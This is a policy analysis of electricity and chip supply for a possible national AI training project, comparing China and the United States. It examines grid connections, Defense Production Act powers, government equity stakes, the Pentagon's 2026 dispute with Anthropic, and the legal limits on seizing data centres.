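At about 1,470 watts of site power per H100, the figure from CoreWeave's filings, a gigawatt can run about 680,000 H100s. A later breakdown in Epoch AI's *AI energy use* attributes about 40% of a site's power to the chips, which would imply 1,750 watts per H100.

Newer chips do much more arithmetic per watt. Dividing the planned power of two Stargate sites by their projected compute gives about 1,200 watts per H100e at Abilene and 430 at Doña Ana County in New Mexico. The efficiency of Chinese chips is harder to estimate, because Epoch AI could not find the rated power of some of them. The last row below is for a hypothetical chip that needs 1.5 times as much electricity as an H100 for the same arithmetic.

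| Hardware | Watts per H100e | Power for 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,470 | 147 MW |
| Abilene's Blackwells | 1,200 | 120 MW |
| Chips planned for Doña Ana County | 430 | 43 MW |
| Chinese chip (assumed) | 2,200 | 220 MW |

On this assumption, a Chinese site would need five times as much power as the New Mexico one for the same compute. But the bill is less alarming than the ratio. Xinhua gives a price of about 0.35 yuan (5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour for renewable electricity in Inner Mongolia. A 100-day run on 100,000 H100s at full power would use about 353 million kilowatt-hours, which would cost:

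353 million × 0.35 yuan ≈ 124 million yuan, or $18 million

The less efficient chips would raise this to about $27 million. Over a full year they would add some $33 million to the bill. That is small beside the chips themselves, since 100,000 H100e of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs would cost around $4 billion at the $20,000 a chip assumed earlier. (Both bills are a little high, because data centres typically draw 60–80% of their capacity on average.)

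The same calculations show that cheap electricity does little to make China more competitive in training. An American operator using the chips planned for Doña Ana County could pay about 26 cents per kilowatt-hour, five times the Inner Mongolian price, and spend no more on electricity per unit of compute than an operator in Inner Mongolia. Chip efficiency matters more than the electricity price because less efficient chips need more transformers, more cooling and a larger grid connection for the same compute.

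### Inner Mongolia's wind and sun

Inner Mongolia has become the preferred place in China for very large sites. Power is cheap, the climate is cool enough for natural cooling nearly ten months of the year, according to Xinhua, and signals reach Beijing in no more than 5 milliseconds. Nine of the country's ten largest computing service providers have opened there. The cool air is a modest advantage, because lowering a site's PUE from 1.3 to 1.15 cuts its electricity use by about 12%, much less than the extra electricity Chinese chips are assumed to need.

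Under China's policy of "computing-electricity coordination", planners put data centres next to wind and solar farms in regions such as Inner Mongolia and Xinjiang, because it's easier to send data east than electricity. Data travels over optical cables with almost no loss, whereas moving several gigawatts across the country requires long high-voltage lines.

How much computing runs there is less clear. Private companies have invested 200 billion yuan (about $30 billion) there. If that includes chips, it would pay for roughly 0.7 gigawatts of server power at American prices. If it covers only buildings and their equipment, and China builds at half the American cost, it would pay for about 4 gigawatts. Neither estimate includes the state carriers' sites. Even 0.7 gigawatts is a lot for Chinese AI, because the 2.2 million H100e that China plausibly had in mid-2026 would need only 3.2 gigawatts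 if they were all as efficient as H100s, and 4.9 gigawatts if they all matched the assumed Chinese chip.

Wind and solar power are poorly suited to training runs, which draw about the same power day and night. If solar panels deliver a fifth of their rated output on average, a gigawatt of panels could run a gigawatt data centre only a fifth of the time, and a 100-day training run would take 500 days. Running without interruption would take 5 gigawatts of panels, plus batteries holding about 14 gigawatt-hours to cover a single night. Wind helps because it often blows at night, but it can also drop for days.

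Chips cost so much more than electricity that leaving them idle when wind and solar output falls would be the most expensive option. In practice, a large site needs a grid connection and power stations that can run on demand, and in Inner Mongolia many of those burn coal. Data centres described as "computing beside wind and solar" are near wind and solar farms, but they rely on this backup on still winter nights. The quoted price may not include it.

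China Mobile's contracts suggest that electricity is not limiting Chinese companies. The company is building gigawatt-scale parks, according to China Daily. With chips like the Chinese one assumed here, its 7 gigawatts of contracted data centres could run about 3.2 million H100e, which is more than China's current stock. Filling them would take more than three and a half years of Huawei's entire output at the 2026 rate.

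### Waiting for a connection in the United States

The United States has plenty of electricity in total. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) argues that the difficulty is getting it to data centres. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* uses the term "speed-to-power" for how quickly a site can get electricity for its chips.

Much of the waiting takes place in connection queues. The largest queue that matters for AI is at PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid and the wholesale power market in 13 states and the District of Columbia. In *The Political Constraint on America’s Data-Center Power Buildout*, Sofi (2026) counts 48.5 gigawatts of planned data centres in the region, about 30% of its peak demand in the summer of 2025. Many of these will never be built, because a developer may apply to several utilities for the same project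 before choosing a location. Each application looks like new demand, and the duplicates delay projects that will be built.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale electricity, tried to speed up grid connections on 18 June 2026. It ordered six regional grid operators to change their rules for large loads or justify keeping them, according to *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*, an analysis by the law firm White & Case. The orders apply to sites that use at least 50 megawatts. FERC thinks a connection study should take 60 to 90 days, while some operators take about nine months. It also wants operators to let a data centre start on interim service while they upgrade the lines, as long as the site can cut its demand when the grid is under strain.

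Progress has been slow. On 9 October, FERC rejected most of PJM's own plan, which included interim service and a "bring your own new capacity" option (Utility Dive, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, 2026). The grid operators filed new proposals on 16 November (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026). Interested parties have 30 days to comment, so the June orders are very unlikely to have led to any connections yet.

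Large sites could get much more power from existing grids if they could pause when demand peaks. Grid companies build for the few hottest or coldest hours of the year, so much of their equipment has spare capacity the rest of the time. *Bridging the Gap*, a Goldman Sachs paper (Long and Lee, 2025), puts this spare capacity at 76–126 gigawatts for customers that can pause for a few hours at a time. By comparison, all the AI data centres in the world had about 30 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. A training run can save its progress and stop, and a site that paused for 100 hours a year would lose only about 1% of its computing time. Serving users is harder to interrupt, though an operator might move some of that work to another region.

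The short supply of transformers and high-voltage breakers, many of which the United States imports, is a separate bottleneck. Developers who avoid the queue by generating their own power from gas need turbines, and the few companies that make large ones have several years of orders to fill. These developers also need a pipeline and an air permit, which can hold up a project after construction has started, as at OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County. FERC's June orders would also make a data centre with its own power plant pay for some grid services even if it takes no electricity from the grid, because the plant still relies on the grid for stability.

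Federal land at a former uranium plant in Ohio gave SB Energy space for a very large campus, but the project still needs new gas-fired power stations and transmission lines.

Delays are common. In an opinion piece, *Slowing data center construction signals the need for pro-growth reforms*, Dorsey and Wagoner (2026) cite a Bloomberg finding that developers had cancelled or delayed half of all planned data centres at the beginning of 2026. Dorsey and Wagoner favour looser regulation, and because the figure combines cancellations with delays, it can overstate how many projects were abandoned. Construction has continued despite these setbacks, including at Abilene, which has a million H100e.

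### The determinations of April 2026

On 20 April 2026 Trump signed two determinations on electricity under the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president fund industrial capacity for national defence. The Federal Register's *Presidential Determination No. 2026-10* (2026) covers grid equipment, including transformers, transmission lines, substations and circuit breakers, and the materials and tools for making them. It finds American capacity to make this equipment "dangerously limited". *Presidential Determination No. 2026-09* (2026) is much broader, covering "large-scale energy and energy-related infrastructure", from engineering and site preparation to permitting and early-stage finance.

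Both measures authorise the Energy Department to buy goods, commit to buying them, or financially support companies that will make them, and both waive several of the law's usual conditions for such spending. Neither specifies a sum or mentions AI or data centres. They allow the department to pay for permitting but give it no power to issue a state's permit or order a utility to connect a customer.

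The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, wrote soon afterwards in *Trump's DPA Play* that the necessary funding had not yet appeared. Trump had signed three more determinations at the same time, for natural gas, coal and oil, and all five would compete for staff and money. The most obvious source of funding was $1 billion that Congress had already provided for DPA work, but the Defense Department might have committed some of it to a deal with MP Materials, a mining company.

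Since then the department has announced two awards from DPA funds, as well as several ordinary grants for the grid:

| Announced in 2026 | Federal money | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June | up to $500 million | 13 coal plants and a coal export terminal | DPA |
| 24 September | $1.9 billion | 31 transmission projects in 26 states, 23 GW | Grid grants |
| 13 October | $250 million | Grid projects of the Tennessee Valley Authority, 2.5 GW | Grid grants |
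| 16 October | up to $50 million | Power lines in Virginia and West Virginia, 290 MW | DPA |
| 30 October | $237 million | Manufacturing and reuse of grid components | Grid grants |

The largest DPA award went to coal. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Expand Coal Capacity* doesn't name the determination behind the award, but it is probably the separate one for coal. Keeping coal plants open may help supply data centres, though $75 million of the award is for a terminal in Oakland that would ship coal abroad.

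The project in Virginia and West Virginia is the clearest result of the April determination on the grid. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Virginia and West Virginia Transmission Project* (2026) describes how engineers will get more power through existing lines by replacing old wires with ones that carry more current and installing sensors that show how much power a line can safely take in the weather at the time. The extra 290 megawatts could power about 200,000 H100s if data centres got all of it. The department expects this to be one to four years faster than conventional upgrades, but the project will still take 48 months. In October the department announced only that it intended to fund the project, so the determination has almost certainly not added any capacity yet.

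The ordinary grants are much larger. The Department of Energy expects the September awards, listed in *Energy Department Announces Speed to Power Investments Across 26 States* (Department of Energy, 2026), to add 23 gigawatts of capacity, according to *Advanced transmission projects get $1.9B in DOE funding* (Howland, 2026). Even half of that would do far more for data centres than the DPA has. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, will add $331 million of its own to the $250 million, according to *Energy Department Backs Major Grid Expansion Across Eight States to Strengthen Reliability* (Department of Energy, 2026), though the final terms depend on signed agreements and permits. *Energy Department Announces Over $230 Million Funding Opportunity to Strengthen America's Grid* (Department of Energy, 2026) only invites applications.

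The balance may shift because the Department of Energy is turning to Defense Production Act (DPA) money as an older infrastructure grant runs out, according to *DOE turns to defense funds to squeeze more from power grid* (Boudreau, 2026). But the two DPA awards already total up to $550 million, more than half of the $1 billion. At $44 billion per gigawatt, private companies spend $1 billion on about 23 megawatts of servers.

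### Who pays, and who can refuse

Opposition to data centres has grown along with the queues, in large part because of electricity bills. PJM pays power stations up to three years in advance to be available, and it uses demand forecasts to decide how much capacity to buy. A planned data centre can therefore raise everyone's bills before it is built. Sofi cites the market's independent monitor, which calculated that PJM's auction for 2027–2028 cost $16.4 billion and would have cost $6.5 billion less without data centres. Data centres that were only forecast accounted for $6.2 billion of that difference.

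This calculation doesn't prove that data centres caused the whole increase, because it assumes that the supply of power stations would have been nearly the same without them, and slow construction of new plants also pushed prices up. The auction also had a price cap and a price floor, and the monitor thinks the floor made data centres' effect look smaller than it was. In March 2026, large technology companies promised the White House that they would pay the full cost of the infrastructure they need, but state regulators decide how much of that cost households pay.

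In July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed a one-year moratorium on new hyperscale data centres so that residents wouldn't pay for lines and equipment built for customers that might never arrive. By then legislators in 12 states had proposed moratoria and at least 54 local ones had passed, according to Dorsey and Wagoner. They also cite a Quinnipiac poll in which 65% of Americans opposed a data centre in their own community. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, by CNBC's count. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

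The federal government has limited means of overruling the states, which control local distribution and retail prices and decide which power plants may be built and where. In October 2025 the Energy Department asked FERC to claim authority over connecting large customers directly to interstate lines. State regulators objected, and in June FERC declined to claim any new jurisdiction, although one commissioner warned that it would do so "if our hand is forced". FERC rejected PJM's plan in October partly because it thought the plan intruded on the states' powers. Neither FERC's orders nor the April determinations would lift New York's moratorium.

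The government has been bolder with existing power plants. The Department of Energy has repeatedly used emergency orders to stop Consumers Energy, a Michigan utility, from closing its J.H. Campbell coal plant, which was due to retire in 2025. A federal appeals court struck down one of the orders, ruling that the department had exceeded its authority. The department still issued a seventh on 13 November 2026, as Walton (2026) reports in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*. The utility says it has spent more than $300 million keeping the plant open. Emergency orders can evidently keep an old plant running while the courts review them, but they can't create a new transmission line, which needs land, equipment and a builder.

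The resistance may matter less to a national training project than the number of moratoria suggests, because the project would need only a handful of sites and could choose states that want them. Texas already has the Abilene site, and its main grid is outside the scope of FERC's June orders. The greater danger is that one of those states could withdraw its support after construction has begun. The pause in Texas's gas permits was a mild example.

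### Short of chips, short of power

The common claim is right about China. China connected about 429 gigawatts of new generating capacity in 2024, roughly ten times as much as the United States. Most of it was wind and solar, but even if the new plants average only a fifth of their rated output, they would supply 86 gigawatts. That is nearly four times the 22 gigawatts China would need for its 2030 computing target of about 9.9 million H100e, using chips like the assumed Chinese one.

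The American half of the claim needs more qualification. If the location of compute is a fair guide to power, the United States had about 22 of the world's 30 gigawatts of AI capacity at the end of 2025. It has kept adding more compute than any other country, which suggests it has not run out of electricity. Epoch AI's researchers argued in December 2025 that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought. The slack that Long and Lee describe supports this view, provided data centres agree to pause and grid operators let them connect on those terms. The 7.4 gigawatts that Epoch AI has estimated for an American national project would use less than a tenth of that slack.

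Sustaining the pace of new connections is harder. Nvidia's expected output for 2026 is 23 million H100e, which at Abilene's efficiency would need about 28 gigawatts, nearly as much as all existing AI data centres. If three-quarters of those chips went to American sites, the country would have to connect about 21 gigawatts within about a year, around half of all the generating capacity it added in 2024. More efficient chips will reduce the requirement, but if a company gets its power a year late, its chips will lose value while they sit in storage.

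Power also limits the size of a single site, to different degrees in the two countries. A state could avoid the problems of training across several cities by moving its best servers to one campus. China's usable stock was perhaps 220,000 to 550,000 H100e. Even 550,000 H100e would need only 0.8 gigawatts with chips as efficient as the H100, or 1.2 gigawatts with the assumed Chinese chip, so one of China Mobile's gigawatt-scale parks could hold nearly all of the stock once the park was finished.

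The equivalent American pool is about 3 million H100e, which would need 3.6 gigawatts at Abilene's efficiency. That is three times the power planned for Abilene and more than is planned for any other Stargate site except the one in Ohio. Leaving the servers where they already have electricity and laying cable between them would be quicker than building one site for them. Even Abilene took 29 months from land clearing to the last building, so a government that wanted a larger single site in 2027 would have to take over one whose construction began at least a year ago.

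## What Washington can compel, buy or own

To take over a site that someone else is building, the American government would need either the owner's agreement or a law that lets it act without one. Its options for getting private compute differ mainly in how much they depend on the owner's consent. They range from buying compute with a large budget to seizing the building, as Harry Truman did with the country's steel mills in 1952 until the Supreme Court stopped him.

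### Buying computing time

Renting is the least contentious route and might be enough. A million H100e would cost about $4 billion to rent for 100 days, a small sum next to a defence budget of around a trillion dollars a year. The Pentagon already buys this sort of service. In 2022 it awarded Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion in total, and in 2025 it signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. The AI agreements are tiny by a frontier lab's standards. $200 million would rent 12,500 H100e for a year at the average price OpenAI paid in 2025.

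Congress has to provide the money. Since October 2026 a stopgap law has held funding for most federal programmes at the previous year's level, and it runs until 11 December. The law bars using defence funds to start new production or raise production rates, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Renting servers isn't production in the usual sense, but a new programme costing billions would probably need its own appropriation.

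The government also needs a willing seller, as Anthropic had in xAI. If the best campuses are all under long leases, an agency using normal procurement can only wait its turn or offer more money.

### The Energy Department's own machines

The government's largest computers are at the Energy Department's national laboratories. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an order directing the department to combine the laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into one research platform. The order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project, but the mission is meant to speed up science in many fields and depends on funding from Congress.

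The table converts the main machines to H100e using their makers' peak 8-bit rates.

| Machine | Laboratory | AI chips | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Livermore, California | 44,544 AMD MI300A | 44,000 |
| Aurora | Argonne, Illinois | 63,744 Intel Max | 54,000 |
| Frontier | Oak Ridge, Tennessee | about 38,000 AMD MI250X | 7,000 |
| Equinox | Argonne, Illinois | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 23,000 |
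| Solstice | Argonne, Illinois | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 230,000 |

El Capitan, Aurora and Frontier were running before the mission began. Together they provide about 105,000 H100e, or 6% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Frontier would count for twice as much at 16 bits, because its chips run no faster at lower precision. The Energy Department, Nvidia and Oracle announced the two Blackwell machines in October 2025. Those machines would bring the total to about 360,000 H100e, a fifth of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 and roughly a third of Abilene's today.

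At the precisions used for training, Equinox and Solstice together have about a ninth of China's reported computing capacity, assuming that China's figure is for 16-bit numbers. Nvidia advertises 2,200 exaflops for the pair, slightly more than the 2,185 exaflops that China reports for the whole country. Nvidia's figure implies 20,000 trillion operations per second for each chip, a rate that a Blackwell reaches only on 4-bit numbers and specially arranged data.

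Solstice is the only one of the five that could attempt a frontier training run. In 100 days at 40% utilisation it would perform about 8 × 10^26 FLOP, less than a quarter of what Abilene could do. Equinox is at the same laboratory and also uses Blackwell chips, but it would add only a tenth as much compute. The other three use AMD or Intel chips, and two of them are in other states. El Capitan also simulates nuclear weapons, and scientists compete for time on Aurora and Frontier. The department could legally clear all five machines for one project, but doing so would upset many people and yield little compute.

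The federal government may share its newer machines with the companies that supply them. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the companies would provide the hardware and capital for Lux and Discovery, two AMD systems planned for Oak Ridge, while the Department of Energy would host them and both sides would share the computing time.

Dodge (2024), in *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act*, argues that Washington should own more computing capacity. A few firms control cloud computing, so a public alternative would add competition, make the supply more resilient and support research for public purposes. These are decent reasons for a public cloud, but Dodge's plan would start with thousands of chips, and a national training project would need hundreds of thousands.

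### A shareholder in forty companies

Washington could instead buy stakes in the companies that have the chips. In August 2025 the government bought 433 million shares in Intel, a 9.9% stake that made it the company's largest shareholder (Klaassen, 2026, *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*). Much of the $8.9 billion price came from factory grants that the government had promised Intel but not yet paid. By November 2026 the government had stakes in 40 companies, in fields including chips, critical minerals, quantum computing and nuclear energy.

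The government may take stakes in AI developers next. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) relays reports from June that White House officials had been discussing the idea with Sam Altman for more than a year. OpenAI would donate shares to a fund that might pay dividends to American households. Trump confirmed the discussions and described a scheme in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner with the companies". The same week, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take 50% of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and Trump said his and Sanders's views on the economics weren't that far apart.

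A small stake would give the government very little computing power. Intel said in 2025 that the government's shares came with no board seat and that the government would normally vote with the board. The fund under discussion would distribute profits, which would not in itself let the government decide how OpenAI's chips are used.

Owning half of OpenAI or Anthropic would give the government a strong say over the lab's leases, software and staff. A stake in a cloud company would be less useful for the price, because half of Microsoft or Alphabet would cost more than a trillion dollars and the hardware would still be subject to customers' contracts.

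Advocates of public stakes argue that the government already supports these industries with grants, land and trade policy, so taxpayers should share in the gains. Critics at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, object first to the legal basis. *The Government’s Unprecedented Equity Portfolio Has a Distressingly Weak Legal Foundation* (Lincicome, 2026) finds no explicit authority for any of the deals. *Congress Should Stop, Not Enshrine, Equity Stakes in Private Companies by Government* (DeHaven, 2026) calls on Congress to make clear that the executive can't acquire such stakes. In November, as senators considered the question in their defence bill, *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* (DeHaven, 2026) highlighted a warning that a future government could use ownership to push partisan or moral agendas.

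Klaassen adds in Lawfare, a national security law publication, that earlier bailouts were meant to rescue companies, whereas the government is taking these stakes to gain control and has no exit strategy. "Control" seems too strong for the Intel deal, given its terms. The lack of an exit strategy is a better objection, because a government that regulates a lab, buys from it and profits from its shares has conflicting interests until it sells them. Lincicome's legal point may matter less in practice, since a company that agreed to a deal has little reason to challenge it in court.

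### The Defense Production Act, title by title

All of these routes need somebody's agreement. The DPA is the main law that lets the government act without it. Congress passed it in September 1950, less than three months after the Korean War began, and modelled it on the War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942. Its seven original titles let the president requisition property, set wages and prices, settle labour disputes and control credit, among other things (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*). Congress let those four powers lapse in 1953 and kept Titles I, III and VII.

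Under Title I, the president can require a company to accept defence contracts and to put them ahead of its other work. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities.

Title III contains the power to pay, through loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and equipment for private factories. Trump used it for the April 2026 determinations on electricity. Dodge argues that it could also buy GPUs, but the fund behind it is small. By law, no more than $750 million of unspent money can carry over from year to year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). At $30,000 a chip:

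$750 million ÷ $30,000 = 25,000 H100s

Spending more than $50 million on one industrial shortfall also requires an act of Congress, although presidents often waive that rule. The Pentagon has asked for much more for 2027, about $30.4 billion, close to what Abilene cost. It wants $18.8 billion of that for chemicals, critical materials, missiles and munitions.

Title VII contains definitions and various smaller powers. Joe Biden used its information-gathering authority in a since-rescinded order that required AI developers to report on their training runs. Another provision gives companies antitrust protection when they cooperate under a voluntary agreement with the government. This provision has attracted much less attention than Title I, but it could help if rival labs were willing to pool their chips.

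Most of the president's DPA powers are temporary, and on 5 December 2026 they had six days left unless Congress renewed them. Congress had originally set them to expire on 30 September. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft from August, moved the date to 11 December. The stopgap law signed on 2 September contains a division with the same name, as the Congressional Record's *Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027* shows, and its funding also runs to 11 December.

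The Defense Production Act has lapsed at least twice in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Congress backdated the 1991 renewal. During a lapse, agencies can't issue new priority contracts, but existing ones stay in force, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. A lapse would be awkward if the government needed computing power at the time, but otherwise it would probably be only a nuisance.

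A House bill, which a committee approved 41–0 in April, would extend the Act to 2031 and raise the fund's limit to $2 billion. It would also restrict Title I to national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The Congressional Research Service thinks this could be a serious restriction, but the president is the one who declares national emergencies.

People disagree about whether the Defense Production Act (DPA) should reach so far. CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* argues that existing laws can govern AI and that an updated DPA could be one of the most important, because AI depends on hardware and computing capacity as well as data and talent. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, published by Cato, objects that a wartime law has become a general tool for subsidising favoured industries, under an ever wider definition of national defence. The federal awards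 for coal plants in 2026 support Grabow's description, but they don't settle whether the Act would be a bad tool for compute, which has a clearer military use.

### Ordering computing first

A president who wants compute quickly could try to use Title I, which covers "materials, services, and facilities". Computing seems to fit all three. Under the U.S. Code, materials include products and components, and therefore AI servers. Facilities are buildings of nearly every kind except farms, churches and private houses, along with services relating to a building's use. Services include any effort needed to use a "critical technology item", and the president decides which technologies are critical.

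A priority order is an ordinary contract that an agency marks as "rated". The supplier must move it ahead of unrated work if that is the only way to deliver on time, and the agency pays the normal price. BIS, the export-control bureau, sets the rules for most industrial products. Wilful refusal is a crime with a maximum penalty of a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a hyperscaler, but the prison term might deter its executives.

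Agencies already use rated orders for software and IT services. In the Lawfare article *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) says the government's power to have its orders filled before other customers' is well established. His example is access to Anthropic's models, but the reasoning should apply equally to renting a standard cluster of Nvidia chips.

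The other uses of Title I are more doubtful:

| Demand | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Serve the government first with an existing product | Settled and in regular use |
| Accept a new contract for an existing service | In the statute, but largely untested |
| Ration capacity among users | In the statute, but barely used since the Korean War |
| Supply a product without its usual terms | Contested |
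| Make a product that the company doesn't sell | Doubtful |
| Surrender ownership of the hardware | Not in the Act since 1953 |

By default, a supplier may reject a rated order for a service it doesn't perform. Oracle rents out large clusters, so it could hardly use this exception, but a company that kept all its chips for its own products might. It is unclear how a court would treat an order that removed an existing tenant from a whole campus. The Act's text seems to allow it, because a rated contract takes priority over "any other contract or order". The Act also protects suppliers from damages for breaking other contracts to comply, so OpenAI would have difficulty suing Oracle if Oracle gave Abilene's chips to the government under such an order.

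Allocation goes further, since the government decides how much each user gets. During the Korean War it rationed aluminium and copper between military and civilian production. Current regulations describe three kinds of allocation order. A set-aside makes a company reserve capacity for rated orders, a directive tells it to do or stop doing something, and an allotment limits how much of a material it may use. If cloud companies and labs had to set aside a tenth of the 11 or 12 million H100e running in the United States at the end of 2025, the government would get more than a million, but they would be spread across many sites. For a single training run, a directive covering one large campus would be much more useful.

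This would resemble Beijing's reported influence over SMIC's output, except that American companies could read the order and challenge it in court. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president has to find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without seriously disrupting civilian supply. AI chips could probably pass that test in 2026. Courts are also sceptical when the executive claims a vast power under an ambiguous law, a principle called the major questions doctrine. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court recently used it to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. But Congress plainly intended the DPA to direct industry, so a challenge to ordinary priority orders would be weak.

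The Act has two other limits that matter for a training project. Title I excludes employment contracts, so the government could order a lab to perform a service but couldn't make its engineers stay. The government also can't use the Act to compel foreign factories. Nvidia would have to put a federal order ahead of other customers' orders, but a president couldn't require the same of TSMC's plants in Taiwan or SK Hynix's in Korea.

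### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

The government came close to testing Title I on an AI company in February 2026. Anthropic's Pentagon contract barred the use of its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts within 180 days. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to agree.

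Officials threatened either to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk or to invoke the DPA and use its software anyway, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). Rozenshtein points out that the two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to the military and the second that its product is indispensable. Some experts told the Associated Press that using the Act this way would be unprecedented (Grantham-Philips, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*).

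Rozenshtein separates two demands that the Pentagon could have made under the Act. The first would have been for the same Claude without the contractual restrictions. The government would argue that this was an existing product on different terms, and Anthropic would argue that the restrictions were part of the product. Neither argument is certain to win, but he thinks the breadth of the allocation power slightly favours the government. The second would have been for Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove its safety behaviour. That looks much more like a new product, and demanding it might also violate the company's freedom of speech.

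No court had to decide, because the administration acted on its other threat instead. Lawfare reported that by that Friday the administration had apparently dropped the DPA in favour of a supply-chain-risk designation and a government-wide ban, and argued that the designation exceeded what the statute allowed. Anthropic sued.

In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld another by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The two designations rest on different laws, so the rulings conflict less than they seem to. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and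 the ruling against it still stood in mid-November.

The episode suggests that Washington can more easily punish an AI company through procurement than compel it by law. Hegseth had a plausible claim under the DPA and had set the deadline himself, yet the government used its buying power instead. It may have doubted that it would win, or preferred a quicker penalty. Rozenshtein observes that threats can work without a court ruling. Other AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, but Anthropic showed that a determined company can refuse and keep the dispute going for months.

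The dispute is much weaker evidence about hardware. The Pentagon wanted Claude on the Pentagon's terms and never asked for the chips Anthropic uses, most of which belong to other companies. An order for rented servers would avoid the most difficult questions in the case, because a server has no usage policy on weapons and a cloud company doesn't express an opinion by switching one on. Oracle or Amazon would have fewer arguments against such an order than Anthropic had in its case. But servers alone would not give the government a lab's training code or the people who understand it, and trying to compel those would raise the same questions as the February dispute.

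If companies that supply the Pentagon had to cut all ties with Anthropic, the lab could lose its computing capacity, which a speaker on a Lawfare podcast called "effectively a death sentence". Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic with computing, are both large government contractors. The broadest reading of the requirement evidently didn't prevail, since Anthropic expanded its agreements with both companies in April. Still, the government might be able to cut a lab off from its chips by pressuring its suppliers, without gaining the use of the chips itself.

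### Seizing a data centre

In April 1952, with the country fighting in Korea and steelworkers about to strike, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the nation's steel mills. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had no authority to do so. The Defense Production Act then still contained a power to requisition property, but the government conceded that it had not met the conditions for using it and argued that the procedure was too slow for the crisis.

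Under Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, now the usual guide to such cases, a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action and weakest when Congress has ruled it out. A president who seized data centres today would have a weak case under this test, because Congress let the DPA's requisition power expire in 1953 and has renewed the rest of the Act more than 50 times without restoring it. A court might defer more to the president during a major war than it did over a labour dispute. Congress could also pass a new seizure law, and in an emergency it might do so within days.

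A 1948 provision of the military draft law, still in force, lets the president take possession of a plant if its owner refuses an order for articles that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear programme. The provision covers the production of "articles or materials", which fits a factory better than a data centre that rents out computing. A government lawyer could argue that a trained model is an article, but no court has ruled on this.

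The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation, usually market value, even when it takes private property lawfully. For a temporary taking, the starting point is the rent, which for a million H100e over 100 days would be $4–14 billion at recent prices. The government may also owe compensation for lost business. In *Kimball Laundry* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the owner of an Omaha laundry taken over by the Army during the Second World War was entitled to compensation for the customers it lost. Tenants can have claims too, so at Abilene both Oracle and OpenAI might be owed money. But the government can take possession before it pays, so compensation affects the cost of a seizure more than its speed.

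A president may be tempted to ignore the legal position in the hope of finishing a training run before the courts can stop it. Truman held the steel mills for about eight weeks before he lost in court, which is more than half of a 100-day training run. A company today would ask for a restraining order at once, and courts can grant one within days. The government would then have to stop the run or defy the court. But if the judges let it keep the machines while they considered the case, as they did in 1952, most of the training could be finished before they ruled.

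## Two models of a national project: Epoch AI's and AI 2027's

Whether it is worth a government buying, ordering or seizing other people's chips depends on how large a training run it could do with them. Two publications from 2025 give numbers. Epoch AI estimated what an American project could train by the end of 2027, and AI 2027, a scenario by a group of forecasters, describes China gathering its chips beside a nuclear power station. Enough has happened since to check many of their assumptions.

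### A Manhattan Project for AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, did much to popularise the idea of a state project in 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure location, the leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. He thought the labs might work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or form a joint venture with the government and the cloud companies, and he didn't expect outright nationalisation.

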